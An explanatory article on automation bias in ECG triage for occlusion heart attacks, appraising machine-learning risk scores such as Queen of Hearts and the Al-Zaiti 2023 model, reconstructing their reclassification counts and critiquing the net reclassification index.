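# Automation bias and clinician deference to machine-learning risk scores in ECG triage

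## ECG triage, risk scores and automation bias

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, usually from 12 viewpoints called leads. Ambulance crews and emergency departments record one early for patients with chest pain, because the cause may be a heart attack from a blocked coronary artery, and the heart muscle it supplies keeps dying until someone reopens it. ECG triage means using the tracing to help decide who needs the artery opened immediately, who can wait for blood tests and who can go home. ECG machines have long printed an automated interpretation on the tracing. Machine-learning models now add a risk score, which is a number or category for how likely the patient is to have a specific condition, in this case a blocked artery.

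A paramedic or physician still makes the decision, using the score as one piece of evidence among several. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself, and it can lead to new mistakes even when the score is accurate. Ignoring a score that correctly indicates a blocked coronary artery also harms the patient, because the artery stays blocked.

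### From the ambulance to the decision

The American College of Cardiology (ACC) and the American Heart Association (AHA) set the US standard for managing acute coronary syndromes (ACS), the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. Under their *2025 ACC AHA Guideline for Management of ACS* (2025), a 60-year-old man who calls an ambulance with chest pain should have a 12-lead ECG recorded and interpreted within 10 minutes of first medical contact.

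Tomczak, Gawinski and colleagues (2026), in *Prehospital 12-Lead ECG Teletransmission in Acute Coronary Syndromes*, describe three ways of reading a prehospital ECG: the ambulance crew reads it, a cardiologist reads it remotely, or an algorithm assists. Crews differ in their readings, especially when a pacemaker or left bundle branch block (a conduction fault) distorts the trace. The remote cardiologist cannot examine the patient. Algorithms catch most of the classic patterns but also raise false alarms, which can unnecessarily bring in a catheterisation team (the people who thread a tube into the coronary arteries to open them).

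If the ECG reader finds an ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI), the usual reason for opening an artery in an emergency, the crew drives to a hospital that can do the procedure and alerts it on the way. The ACC/AHA set a goal of 90 minutes from first medical contact to the first device in the artery, and cite evidence that each 30 minutes of delay is associated with a 7.5% increase in the relative risk of death within a year.

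If the reader finds no STEMI, the man goes to the emergency department. A clinician there, typically an emergency physician, reads an ECG within 10 minutes of his arrival and repeats it if the pain persists or his condition changes. Repeating it is worthwhile because, in one US registry, 11% of patients with a final diagnosis of STEMI had a first ECG that did not show it. The physician also measures troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, at arrival and, with a modern high-sensitivity test, again one to two hours later. He then goes home, stays for observation, or has angiography, an X-ray examination of the coronary arteries.

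Waiting for troponin results is safe for most patients but harmful for the few whose blocked artery nobody saw on the ECG. Troponin can still be low early in an occlusion, so these patients may be waiting for a second blood test during the hours when treatment would help most.

### Why some blocked arteries fail the STEMI criteria

The STEMI criteria require the ST segment, a stretch of the trace just after the main spike of each heartbeat, to rise by at least 1 mm in two neighbouring leads. The thresholds are higher for leads V2 and V3, on the front of the chest: 2 mm for men of 40 and over, 2.5 mm for younger men and 1.5 mm for women. Much of the criteria's appeal is that anyone with training can apply them quickly.

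But the STEMI rule is a proxy for the condition that cardiologists treat, occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI). OMI is a heart attack with a full or near-full blockage of a coronary artery, whether or not the ECG meets STEMI criteria. *Occlusive Myocardial Infarction* (Mashiah, Elbassel and Zornitzki, 2026) explains why an occlusion may not meet them. An occlusion at the back of the heart may appear on the standard leads only as ST depression, rather than the expected ST elevation. Very early on, the only change may be a broad, bulky T wave (the hump after the ST segment). The artery may have temporarily reopened, or smaller vessels may be supplying the muscle by another route. Left bundle branch block and pacemakers can hide the pattern altogether.

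Mashiah and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of three studies, with 23,704 patients in total, in which ST elevation identified only 43.6% of occlusions. The rule also produces false alarms. Nyström, Björkelund and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Occlusion Myocardial Infarctions in the Emergency Department Using Artificial Intelligence*, cite a study in which 36% of emergency-department STEMI activations involved no acute occlusion.

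OMI has no internationally accepted definition. Cardiologists have good reasons to want patients with occlusions found sooner, but nobody has yet shown that treating patients by OMI instead of STEMI improves their outcomes. Several randomised trials have compared earlier with later angiography in patients without ST elevation, but none of them picked out the patients with occlusions.

### HEAR and HEART

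Physicians also use bedside scores to judge how worrying a chest pain is. To calculate a HEART score, the clinician gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five items (history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin), for a total between 0 and 10. *Risk Scores for Patients with Chest Pain* reports that the mean risk of a heart attack, an artery-opening procedure, bypass surgery or death within six weeks is 0.9% in the low class (0–3 points), 12% in the intermediate class (4–6) and 65% in the high class (7–10). HEART therefore covers a broader set of outcomes than an OMI model, which targets an occlusion on the day.

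HEAR is the HEART score without troponin, so a clinician can calculate it before any blood result arrives. Its class boundaries vary with the user. *Chest pain in the emergency room*, for example, has only two classes, with low risk below 2 points.

For the man of 60, the ECG item can decide the risk class. Suppose his history is moderately suspicious (1 point), his age is between 45 and 64 (1), he smokes (1) and his troponin is normal (0). If the physician reads his ECG as normal, his score is 3, which is in the low class. If the physician sees a nonspecific abnormality, his score is 4, which is in the intermediate class, where the mean risk is about thirteen times higher. A printed "normal" that sways the physician's reading would therefore also change the score, which looks like independent evidence.

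### A printed statement and a model's score

A computerised ECG reading is a diagnostic statement, usually produced by hand-written rules that use measurements such as the height of the ST segment. A deep-learning model instead learns directly from the raw waveform or an image of it, without a list of features chosen in advance (Chen, Huang and Hou, 2026, *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases*).

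In a Swedish study, *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction*, Lindow, Nyström and colleagues (2026) ran a model called Queen of Hearts on stored ECGs. The Slovak company Powerful Medical makes the model and trained it on more than 18,000 ECGs, with angiography results as the reference. US regulators have authorised it. It outputs a score from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as positive.

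The first patient was a 68-year-old woman with an occlusion. The model correctly flagged her with a score of 0.93, but the printed statement described an "early repolarization pattern", which is usually a harmless variant. The second was a 62-year-old man, also with an occlusion. The model missed it with a score of 0.49, just below the cutoff, but the printed statement correctly read "Septal ST elevation, consider acute infarct".

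The statement about the man gives a finding and its location, so a physician can check whether the ST segment rises in the leads over the septum (the wall between the heart's two lower chambers). A score of 0.93 doesn't identify any feature of the tracing to check. A hospital can display the number, a class such as low, intermediate or high (as with the 2023 OMI risk score, discussed in the next section), or only an alert when the number passes the cutoff. With an alert-only display, a clinician couldn't distinguish the man's score of 0.49 from a score of 0.01.

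The score may also differ from the patient's actual probability of occlusion. Of the 480 Swedish patients who scored above 0.5, more than half scored above 0.9, but only 243 of the 480 had an occlusion. A physician who read a score of 0.93 as a 93% chance of occlusion would be badly overconfident.

### Four measures of accuracy

Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients with chest pain, 60 of whom (6%) have an occlusion. These numbers are invented.

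| | Occlusion | No occlusion | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Score positive | 51 | 94 | 145 |
| Score negative | 9 | 846 | 855 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who test positive, 51 of 60, or 85%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition who test negative, 846 of 940, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, 51 of 145, or 35%. Negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct, 846 of 855, or 99%.

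The negative predictive value sounds close to certainty, even though nine of the 60 occlusions were missed. It is high mostly because occlusion is rare. Someone who declared all 1,000 patients free of occlusion without looking at any ECGs would have a negative predictive value of 94%.

A high negative predictive value is less informative when the condition is rare. Only 1.9% of patients in the study by Lindow and colleagues had an occlusion, so declaring every patient free of occlusion would achieve a negative predictive value of 98.1%. Queen of Hearts achieved 99.1% but missed 224 of the 467 occlusions. Lowering its cutoff from 0.5 to 0.05 would have increased the number of occlusions found from 243 to 300, but also the number of false alarms from 237 to 818.

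### Automation bias and reliance

Mosier and colleagues define automation bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring, quotes this definition and traces the idea to studies of aviation and healthcare. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error.

A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of ECGs on which the computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting.

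An omission error means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A physician who was reassured by "early repolarization" on the Swedish woman's tracing and sent her to wait for troponin would have made one. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as "Normal"* (Karim, Helseth and colleagues, 2025) examines occlusions on tracings that conventional software had passed as normal. Triage makes this error more likely because most patients have no occlusion and most outputs are reassuring. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes reports that automation bias is strongest when the machine labels a case normal. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision support, has a separate term, "AI Omission Trust", for treating a low score or a missing alert as active reassurance.

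Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring correct advice. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, calls the results "errors of dismissal". A physician who dismissed the woman's 0.93 because they were tired of false alarms would be making this kind of error. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In these cases, that means acting on the woman's 0.93 and overriding the man's 0.49 because ST elevation is visible on his ECG.

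Deference is adopting the machine's answer without an independent judgement that supports it, whether or not the answer is correct. Suppose two physicians assess the Swedish woman. One sees 0.93 and calls the catheterisation team without looking at the tracing. The other studies the tracing, finds changes that suggest an occlusion, and also calls the team. Both are right, and the hospital's records of the two decisions could be identical. Their decisions would differ for the Swedish man, because the first physician would read 0.49 as negative and leave him waiting.

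A physician can also examine an ECG carefully and reach the same wrong conclusion as the model without deferring to it, so counting errors does not show which physicians are checking the ECGs themselves.

Counting correct decisions also cannot distinguish a physician who copies Queen of Hearts for every patient from one who sends nobody for emergency treatment. Either would have been right 98.1% of the time in the Swedish study.

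Advice can also improve overall accuracy even when automation bias causes some errors. Goddard gave 26 general practitioners 20 simulated prescribing cases each, with computer advice that was correct 70% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 50.4% before the advice to 58.3% after it. The advice led them to correct a wrong prescription in 13.1% of cases and to change a right one to a wrong one in 5.2%. Reporting only the average improvement of eight points would have hidden the errors that the advice caused.

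### How accurate current models are on their own

Lindow and colleagues tested the Queen of Hearts model on 24,511 people who came to five Swedish emergency departments with chest pain in 2017 and 2018, one of the largest tests so far in ordinary emergency patients. The model detected 52% of the occlusions, compared with 23% for the STEMI criteria, 32% for the printed computer statement and 41% for an extended set of ECG criteria. It did not produce more false alarms than the STEMI criteria, with a specificity of 99% against 98%. About half of its positive results were correct, compared with 17% for the STEMI criteria. Three of the authors hold shares in Powerful Medical, though the company did not know which patients had occlusions when it ran the software.

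Nyström and colleagues built a different model on the same group of patients and tested it on a held-out quarter of them. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random patient with an occlusion above a random patient without one. The AUC was 0.88 with medical history and ECG. Adding the first troponin raised it to 0.95, but the troponin result can take up to 45 minutes.

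Sensitivities are much higher in studies of patients whom clinicians had already selected. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction* covers 2,523 US patients for whom someone had activated the catheterisation team. The model flagged 93.8% of the heart attacks with a culprit artery and cleared 79.7% of the patients who had no heart attack. Cooper, Genova and colleagues (2025), in *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, report a similar pattern, with a sensitivity of 89.2% and 86 of 118 false activations correctly classified as negative. The Swedish patients were harder to classify because ambulance crews there take recognised STEMI cases straight to the catheterisation laboratory or the coronary care unit, so the emergency departments saw only the remaining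 occlusions. A hospital estimating how a model will perform should consider which of these two groups its own patients resemble.

All four studies applied the models to past cases, so no treating clinician saw a score. In Sweden, the comparison of 52% with 23% was between the model and software that applied the STEMI criteria to the tracing, and physicians do more than apply those criteria. In the same data, among patients with occlusions who had angiography, those whom Queen of Hearts would have flagged waited a median of 2.8 hours, against 19 hours for those it would have missed. Physicians were already acting faster for many of the patients the model would have flagged, so its advantage over them is probably smaller than its advantage over the STEMI criteria.

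## What "one in three patients correctly reclassified" measured

The accuracy studies in the last section did not show clinicians the risk scores. One earlier study seems to have done so. *Machine learning for ECG diagnosis and risk stratification of occlusion myocardial infarction* (Al-Zaiti, Martin-Gill and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2023) reported that its risk score, "when combined with the clinical judgment of trained emergency personnel", helped to correctly reclassify one in three patients with chest pain. This is still the best-known claim that clinicians triage better with an ECG model than without one.

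No clinician in the study saw the machine-learning score. The researchers calculated it afterwards from stored ECGs and compared its risk classes with those of HEAR, a bedside score that doesn't use troponin. "One in three" therefore describes what would happen if the machine-learning score's class replaced HEAR's for every patient, which would require clinicians to defer to it every time.

### The patients and the model

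The study covered 7,313 adults who had called an ambulance for chest pain or similar symptoms. The researchers built the model on 4,026 patients from Pittsburgh and tested it on 3,287 from North Carolina, of whom 209 (6.4%) had an occlusion. Testing a model on patients from a different place, called external validation, is a strength of the study because many models perform worse outside the place where they were developed.

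The researchers excluded patients whose STEMI was recognised before they reached hospital, including those whose ECG machine had printed an acute infarction warning. This suits the purpose of the score, which is to find occlusions that the usual system misses. It also means that the comparison left out the easiest cases, as in the Swedish data.

The model is a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. Its inputs are measurements from each tracing, such as the heights and slopes of the waves, rather than the raw waveform. Philips software took 554 of these measurements, and the researchers narrowed them down to 73 using clinical knowledge and automated selection. They then used the forest's estimated probability of OMI to class patients as low risk (below 5), intermediate risk (5 to 20) or high risk (above 20). They chose the cutoffs so that more than 99% of low-risk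 patients would be free of an occlusion and more than half of high-risk patients would have one.

In North Carolina the model's AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.80 for "practicing clinicians" and 0.75 for commercial ECG software. These clinicians were physicians annotating stored ECG images for the study, not the people treating the patients. They marked each tracing yes or no for ischaemic injury (damage from lack of blood), using the standard criteria and their own judgement. The model had learned to predict something narrower, whether an artery was blocked. The reviewers also disagreed fairly often. When two cardiologists read the same 375 tracings, their kappa was 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

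The labels on the AUCs for the physician reviewers and the software may have been switched. A yes-or-no reading has only one cutoff, so its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. The reviewers' published sensitivity and specificity are 0.58 and 0.93, which average 0.76. The software's are 0.79 and 0.80, which average 0.80. The published AUCs are close to these averages, but with the reviewers' and software's values reversed. The model's AUC is higher than both in either case, but its lead over the reviewers may be larger than the paper reports and its lead over the software smaller.

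### A simulated first assessment

Al-Zaiti, Martin-Gill and colleagues (2023) posted a preprint, *Machine Learning for the ECG Diagnosis and Risk Stratification*, five months before the journal version. In the preprint, they describe the comparison more plainly, calling it a decision analysis and writing that they used HEAR "to simulate initial assessment by emergency personnel". In the journal version, they drop the word "simulate" and describe emergency personnel as triaging the patients based on HEAR. Both versions report the same numbers and acknowledge in the limitations that all the analysis took place separately from patient care.

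The results also show that nobody combined the score with a clinician's judgement. In North Carolina, the score alone classed 69% of patients as low risk. HEAR classed 48% as low risk, and Al-Zaiti and colleagues report that applying the score would raise that share by 45%, which is again about 69%. If a clinician's judgement had played any part, at least some patients should have ended up in a different class from the one the score gave them.

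HEAR is also an imperfect stand-in for a paramedic's judgement. In other studies, ambulance staff scored patients themselves. Dutch crews calculated HEART for 1,208 patients in *Prehospital risk stratification in patients with chest pain*. In *Performance of the HEART Score in pre-hospital settings*, ambulance staff and emergency physicians each scored the same 331 patients and agreed only moderately. They agreed least on the history and the ECG, two of HEAR's four items, so a patient's HEAR class depends a good deal on who does the scoring.

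Real clinicians might have done better than the simulation. The score missed 28 occlusions in North Carolina, and 24 of those patients' ECGs showed no diagnostic changes, so rereading them would probably not have helped. But 93% of the 28 patients had had a previous heart attack, compared with 27% of the patients whose occlusions the score caught. A physician who considered that history could have overruled some of the low scores.

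They might also have done worse. When the researchers looked at the ECGs of patients whom the score had correctly moved up, many showed only subtle or nonspecific changes. The model's advice is therefore hardest to check for the patients who stand to gain most from it. The researchers suggest that the score could give clinicians more confidence with such "fuzzy" tracings, but a physician who sees nothing convincing in the tracing may equally well dismiss a high score.

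### Rebuilding the counts

The paper gives most of its reclassification results as percentages, which makes it hard to see how many patients are involved. The table below shows counts reconstructed from those percentages for the 3,287 patients in North Carolina. Only the totals and the 28 missed occlusions are published counts.

| Risk class | HEAR: patients | HEAR: with occlusion | New score: patients | New score: with occlusion |
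|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 1,578 | 16 | 2,268 | 28 |
| Intermediate | 1,610 | 140 | 851 | 91–97 |
| High | 99 | 53 | 168 | 84–90 |
| Total | 3,287 | 209 | 3,287 | 209 |

The ranges are there because the text gives two positive predictive values for the new score's high-risk class, 54% in one paragraph and 50.0% in the next. The HEAR high-risk row is also uncertain because the published figure is a rounded 3% of patients, which could be 83 to 115 people, with about 45 to 62 occlusions among them.

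The new score classifies about 690 more patients as low risk than HEAR does. The negative predictive value falls from 99.0% to 98.8%, which Al-Zaiti and colleagues describe as no loss. But the number of occlusions in the low-risk class rises from about 16 to 28. HEAR kept about 92% of occlusions out of its low-risk class and the new score kept out 87%, so the new score missed more occlusions than the bedside score it would replace.

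In exchange for those 12 extra misses, about 680 more patients without an occlusion get a low-risk label, or roughly 56 for each miss. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to patients labeled low-risk. If they still have repeat ECGs and troponin tests, a miss causes some hours of delay, which is already serious for a blocked artery. If they go home, the harm could be much greater. The next section covers net benefit, which is a way to weigh the extra misses against the extra correct low-risk labels.

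The miss rate also depends on the denominator. The 28 misses are 0.9% of all patients, a little over 1.2% of low-risk patients and 13% of patients with an occlusion. The paper reports a "false-negative rate" of 1.3%, using low-risk patients as the denominator. The term usually means the share of people with the condition whom a test misses, which is 13% here. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection*, repeats the 1.3% under the same name, so a reader who knows the usual definition would conclude that the score misses about one occlusion in 77, when it misses more than one in eight.

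The score does better at the top of the scale. The researchers report that it would detect 85% more patients with an occlusion than HEAR at similar precision. In the reconstruction, that is 30 to 45 more patients in the high-risk class, or about 15 to 22% of all occlusions. An 85% increase is only possible if the size of HEAR's high-risk class was near the bottom of its range. If clinicians acted on the score, these patients could reach the catheterisation laboratory hours earlier, which is the paper's best argument for the model. More than half of the occlusions would still be in the intermediate or low class.

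The class totals can't confirm the "one in three", because they don't show which patients moved. At least 759 patients, or 23%, must have left the intermediate class, and others may have swapped classes without changing the totals. The researchers also report a net reclassification index of 41%, which is not a share of patients, as the next section explains.

### Two cutoffs in one line of results

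For external validation, the paper reports an overall sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.98, but these figures come from different cutoffs. The sensitivity comes from the cutoff of 5, which counts intermediate-risk and high-risk patients as positive, and the specificity comes from the cutoff of 20, which counts only high-risk patients. No published cutoff catches 86% of occlusions while raising a false alarm in only 2% of other patients.

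The next table separates them. The counts are again reconstructions.

| Reading | Occlusions flagged, of 209 | False alarms, of 3,078 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Physician reviewers | 121 | 215 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Commercial software | 165 | 616 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| New score, 5 or above | 181 | 838 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| New score, above 20 | about 90 | about 78 | 0.43 | 0.97–0.98 |

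At the high-risk cutoff, sensitivity is about 0.43, or 0.40 if the lower of the two positive predictive values is right. A hospital that activated its catheterisation team only for high-risk scores would therefore act on fewer than half of the occlusions. Activating the team for every score of 5 or above would catch 87% of occlusions, but more than four in five activations would be false alarms.

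Taking one cutoff at a time also changes the comparison with physicians. At each cutoff, the model beats the reviewers on one measure and does worse on the other. The high-risk class, for example, has about a third as many false alarms as the reviewers but finds about 30 fewer occlusions. The model seems to beat them on both measures by a wide margin only when 0.86 and 0.98, which come from different cutoffs, are placed side by side. A cutoff between 5 and 20 may well beat the reviewers on both, given the model's higher AUC, but the published figures don't include one.

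The same mixing affects the headline improvement in the discussion, where Al-Zaiti and colleagues write that the score raised sensitivity by about 28 percentage points and precision by about 32. The 28 points are the gap between the score at its low cutoff and the physicians, and the 32 points are the gap between the score at its high cutoff and the commercial software. Their preprint gave ranges of 7 to 28 points for sensitivity and 18 to 32 for precision, but the journal version keeps only the top of each range.

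### HEAR predicts more than occlusions

HEAR, like HEART, covers a broader set of outcomes than an OMI model. *Assessment and Application of the Hear Score in Remote Emergency Medicine Outposts*, for instance, tests it against any major cardiac event within 30 days.

Many of the North Carolina patients had serious heart disease but no occlusion. Besides the 209 occlusions, the group included 220 other heart attacks and 108 cases of unstable angina (chest pain from a narrowed artery, without heart muscle damage). Suppose HEAR puts a woman with one of those 220 heart attacks at intermediate risk. That is reasonable by HEAR's own standard, since she needs observation and treatment. If the new score moves her to low risk, the study counts the move as a correct reclassification because she has no occlusion. Some of the new score's advantage over HEAR therefore comes from judging both scores by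 occlusion, which isn't HEAR's standard, but the published percentages don't show how much.

The researchers also built a companion model for any acute coronary syndrome, using the same ECG features. In North Carolina its AUC was 0.79, higher than the reviewers' (0.72) and the software's (0.68). But it was poor at ruling the syndrome out. Its sensitivity was 68.2%, so it would have missed about 171 of the 537 patients who had the syndrome, and its negative predictive value was 92.5%. An ECG alone doesn't seem to hold enough information to rule out the syndrome in a patient with chest pain.

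Al-Zaiti and colleagues warn that a low-risk classification should not lead to less active monitoring, since an occlusion can develop over hours and a low-risk patient may still have another kind of heart attack. Yet they list early discharge among the decisions the score could influence. In the press release from UPMC (2023), the Pittsburgh hospital system, Martin-Gill says the model can help identify low-risk patients who don't need a hospital with a specialised cardiac facility. A busy paramedic who sees "low risk" on a screen could easily take it to mean low risk of anything serious.

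Later reviewers have mixed up the two models. *Revolutionising Acute Cardiac Care With Artificial Intelligence* gives the companion model's AUC, sensitivity and negative predictive value as the results for occlusion, which makes the OMI score look much worse than it is. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* has the right AUC but gives the size of the training set as 7,313 patients, which is the total for the whole study. The original paper is the better source of numbers for appraising the score.

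### Later work by the same group

The researchers acknowledge that the model's 73 features depend on Philips software, so it would need retraining for ECGs processed by another manufacturer's software. They also note that the Pittsburgh and North Carolina patients differed slightly in how common occlusions were and in how accurately physicians read their ECGs. Above all, they call for a prospective study in which clinicians receive the score in real time.

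Most of the group's published work since then has focused on building better models. In *ECG-SMART-NET*, Riek, Akcakaya and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on the waveform itself and reached an average AUC of 0.889, against 0.864 for a random forest on the same patients. They also report sensitivity and specificity at a single cutoff, which are easier to interpret. The best of their ten trained networks detected 74.7% of the occlusion ECGs in the test set, with a specificity of 96.3%. At the same cutoff, it detected only 56.4% in the validation set. Each set had around 100 or fewer occlusion ECGs, so sensitivity can vary widely by chance, and choosing the network that did best on the test set biases the higher figure upward.

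Ji, Riek and colleagues (2026), in *Novel machine learning fusion architectures integrating electrocardiogram representations*, combined a random forest with a neural network and reported an AUC of 0.961 for OMI. This is not directly comparable with the 2023 model's 0.87, because that model was tested on patients from a new region, while the 741 test patients in the 2026 study, 62 of them with an occlusion, came from the same cities as the training patients. The group's *Electrocardiogram-based machine learning for risk stratification of patients* (2025), which examined whether ECG models predict death from any cause, was also observational.

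Getting the score to clinicians has taken longer. In November 2025, the team was designing a dashboard with paramedics, emergency physicians and cardiologists, and had not yet sought funding to test it in a clinical environment, according to the University of Pittsburgh news article *From data to display, Pitt is giving the EKG an upgrade* (Pittwire, 2025). By August 2026, some of the researchers had founded a company, Intellicardio, and were building a real-time interface at a Pittsburgh hospital (Yeomans, *Going the Distance*, 2026). Martin-Gill still described testing in clinical care as the next stage. The dashboard is meant to highlight the parts of the tracing a clinician should look at, which could make a high score easier to check.

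The company plans to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Yeomans notes that it might have to supply more clinical data but would probably not need a full clinical trial. By contrast, *A deep learning ECG model for identification and localization*, by another team that trained an OMI model on 540,372 emergency ECGs, calls for randomised trials of such models with outcomes that matter to patients. It argues that these trials are needed because humans have only a limited ability to oversee a model's detection of OMI.

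## Calculating and interpreting a reclassification gain

Alongside the "one in three" figure, Al-Zaiti and colleagues report a net reclassification index (NRI) of 41% (95% confidence interval 33% to 50%). The NRI summarises how often patients move to a more suitable risk class when a new score replaces an old one. *Evaluating the added predictive ability of a new marker* (Pencina, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2007) introduced it to judge whether a new marker, such as a blood test, improves an existing risk model. Many researchers thought the change in AUC was too insensitive for this purpose.

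### A worked example

A patient with an occlusion should move up a class, and a patient without one should move down. The index takes the net share of each group that moved the right way and adds the two shares together:

NRI = (share of occlusion patients moving up − share moving down) + (share of other patients moving down − share moving up)

In this invented example, an old score and a new score each sort the same 1,000 patients into three classes, and 60 of the patients have an occlusion.

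| Patients | Old class | New: low | New: intermediate | New: high | Total |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| With occlusion | Low | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| | Intermediate | 6 | 17 | 17 | 40 |
| | High | 0 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| | Total | 9 | 21 | 30 | 60 |
| Without occlusion | Low | 400 | 45 | 5 | 450 |
| | Intermediate | 280 | 165 | 15 | 460 |
| | High | 5 | 15 | 10 | 30 |
| | Total | 685 | 225 | 30 | 940 |

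Of the 60 patients with an occlusion, 20 move up and 8 move down, for a net gain of 12, or 20%. Of the 940 without one, 300 move down and 65 move up, for a net gain of 235, or 25%. The NRI is the sum of the two percentages, 45%.

The new score moved 320 of the 1,000 patients (32%) in the right direction and 73 (7%) in the wrong one, a net gain of 24.7% of patients. The NRI of 45% is not a share of all patients. Someone could describe this table as "one in three correctly reclassified", as a net gain for a quarter of patients, or as an NRI of 45%. Al-Zaiti and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at "one in three", but they may have counted the correct moves without subtracting the wrong ones.

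The 20% gain for occlusion patients also obscures a rise in missed occlusions. The new score puts 9 occlusions in the low-risk class, compared with 6 under the old score, a 50% increase. The index still rises because 17 other occlusion patients moved from intermediate to high risk.

### Why 41% is not 41% of patients

In North Carolina the two denominators were 209 patients with an occlusion and 3,078 without. One patient with an occlusion moving up adds 0.48 percentage points to the NRI, about 15 times as much as the 0.03 points added by one patient without an occlusion moving down. The index gives the two shares equal weight, although about 94% of the patients had no occlusion. Its maximum is 200%.

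The paper gives only the sum of the gains in the two groups, so the same 41% could describe very different results. If the whole gain came from patients with occlusion, it would be a net 86 people, or 2.6% of the cohort. If it all came from patients without occlusion, it would be about 1,260 people, or 38%.

The class totals reconstructed in the last section narrow this down but don't determine it. If one of the occlusion patients in the invented table who moved from low to intermediate had moved to high instead, and one who moved from intermediate to high had stayed in intermediate, every row and column total would be the same. But 19 occlusion patients would have moved up instead of 20, and the NRI would be 1.7 points lower. The totals are enough to calculate the index when there are only two classes, but with three it also depends on how many patients move two classes, because a move from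 low to high counts as a single move.

The totals in the reconstructed North Carolina counts are compatible with an NRI from about 21% to 49%. If no patient moved two classes, the NRI would be 30% to 33%, or at most in the high 30s after allowing for rounding in the published percentages. So unless the researchers calculated the index differently, an NRI of 41% probably required some patients to move two classes in the wrong direction, such as occlusion patients falling from HEAR's high class to the new score's low class. Such a fall is a serious error, but it lowers the index no more than a one-class fall.

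The net share of all patients who moved to a better class is easier to estimate, at between 18% and 24%.

A reader would need the full reclassification table to check the 41%. The researchers posted the ECG features and outcomes online, but recalculating the index would also require each patient's HEAR class. The figure is worth checking because mistakes with this index are common. *Net reclassification improvement* (2014), a review of 67 publications in leading clinical journals, found incomplete methods, wrong calculations and frequent misinterpretation.

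### The case against the index

Adding the two shares implies a judgement about how bad a missed occlusion is, and that judgement depends on how common occlusions are. In North Carolina, one patient with an occlusion counted as much as 15 without. In the Swedish emergency departments, where only 1.9% of patients had an occlusion, one such patient would have counted as much as 51 without, even though a missed occlusion does the same damage to the heart in both places.

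With two risk classes, the NRI is the change in the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out that choosing a cutoff to maximise this index treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, which is almost never right in medicine.

With three classes, the index also gives equal weight to moves with very different consequences. Suppose the new score moved 30 more patients without an occlusion from intermediate to high, and another 30 from intermediate to low. The NRI wouldn't change, but the first 30 might have unnecessary angiography, while the second 30 would be spared a few hours of monitoring and blood tests.

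The result also depends on where the class boundaries lie. With a cutoff of 5%, a patient whose estimated risk rises from 4.9% to 5.1% changes class, but one whose risk rises from 6% to 19% doesn't. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* states that reclassification tables are most useful when researchers fix the classes in advance and use them to guide treatment. HEAR's boundaries are meant for a broader set of outcomes than occlusion, which gave the OMI score an advantage from the start.

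*Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* describes a continuous version of the NRI, which some researchers use to avoid cutoffs. This version compares the predicted probabilities directly, but it counts a change from 6.0% to 6.1% as much as a change from 6% to 60%.

The most damaging criticism of the NRI is that it can be positive even when the markers added to a model carry no information. Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2013), in *Net Reclassification Index*, took a simulated dataset of 10,000 people and added four markers of pure noise to a baseline risk model. They fitted the models on 419 people and tested them on the other 9,581. The noise made the predictions slightly worse, lowering the AUC by 0.012, but the NRI was positive and statistically significant. When they repeated the exercise with 100 different random splits, the two-class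 NRI significantly favoured the useless markers in 82 test sets and the continuous NRI did so in 62, while the change in AUC never did.

Janes, Li and Pepe (2014), in *Net risk reclassification p values*, found false-positive rates of 18.8% to 34.4% in test sets of 420 or 840 people, and 63% when they used the training data. The rate was lower with smaller test sets, but still far above the 5% expected of a significance test. They want journals to stop printing P values for the NRI.

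For example, if 100 of the 1,000 patients have a true risk of 10%, then 10 of them have an occlusion and 90 don't. One model correctly assigns them a risk of 10%, which is below the high-risk cutoff of 20%. A second model is identical except that it assigns them 25%, which moves all 100 into the high-risk class. The occlusion component rises by 10 out of 60, or 16.7%, and the non-occlusion component falls by 90 out of 940, or 9.6%. The NRI is therefore +7%, even though the second model contains no new information and its probabilities for these patients are wrong. The NRI is positive because the group's true risk of 10% is above the average of 6%, and moving any such group into a higher class increases the NRI.

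Statisticians call a measure "proper" if, on average, no model can score better than the one with the correct probabilities. The NRI isn't proper. In a simulation, Hilden and Gerds (2014, *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers*) obtained a positive NRI over the model that had generated the data, without adding any information. Pepe, Fang and colleagues (2013, *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)*) prove that a badly calibrated model with a useless marker can have a positive NRI. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the patients to whom it gives a 10% risk have the condition.

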